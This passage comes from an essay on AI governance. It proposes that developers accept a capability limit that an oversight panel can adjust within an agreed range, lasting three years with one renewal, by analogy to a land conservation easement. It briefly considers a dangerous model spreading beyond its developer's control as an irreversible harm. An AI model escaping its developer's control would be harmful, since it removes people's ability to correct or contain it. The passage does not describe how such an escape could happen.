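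Landowners do not usually have to accept tighter restrictions after signing, and developers would resist giving a panel unlimited power, but they could agree on a range in advance. If the range for loss ran from 0.76 to 0.68, the panel could choose any limit within it as researchers learned more, but would need the developers' consent to go outside it.

The whole agreement would expire after three years, but the holder could extend it once for two more. This resembles the renewal option the farmer might have given her land trust, except that the holder would not have to pay to use it. Without the option, each developer could demand better terms just when stopping had become most expensive.

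Some critics would reject even a well-designed limit as too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If no safeguards could make such a system safe, an agreement that lets developers proceed once their safeguards pass is a mistake. The holder would need the power, for as long as the agreement lasted, to find that no developer had passed.

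Keeping a limit that is too strict also does harm. If the limit delayed a model that could help find a cure for a disease, some patients would die waiting. The holder could correct that mistake by lifting the limit, though too late for those patients. But if a dangerous model spread beyond its developer's control, the mistake could not be undone, just as a wood cleared for housing could not be restored. The panel should therefore require stronger evidence to loosen the limit than to keep it.
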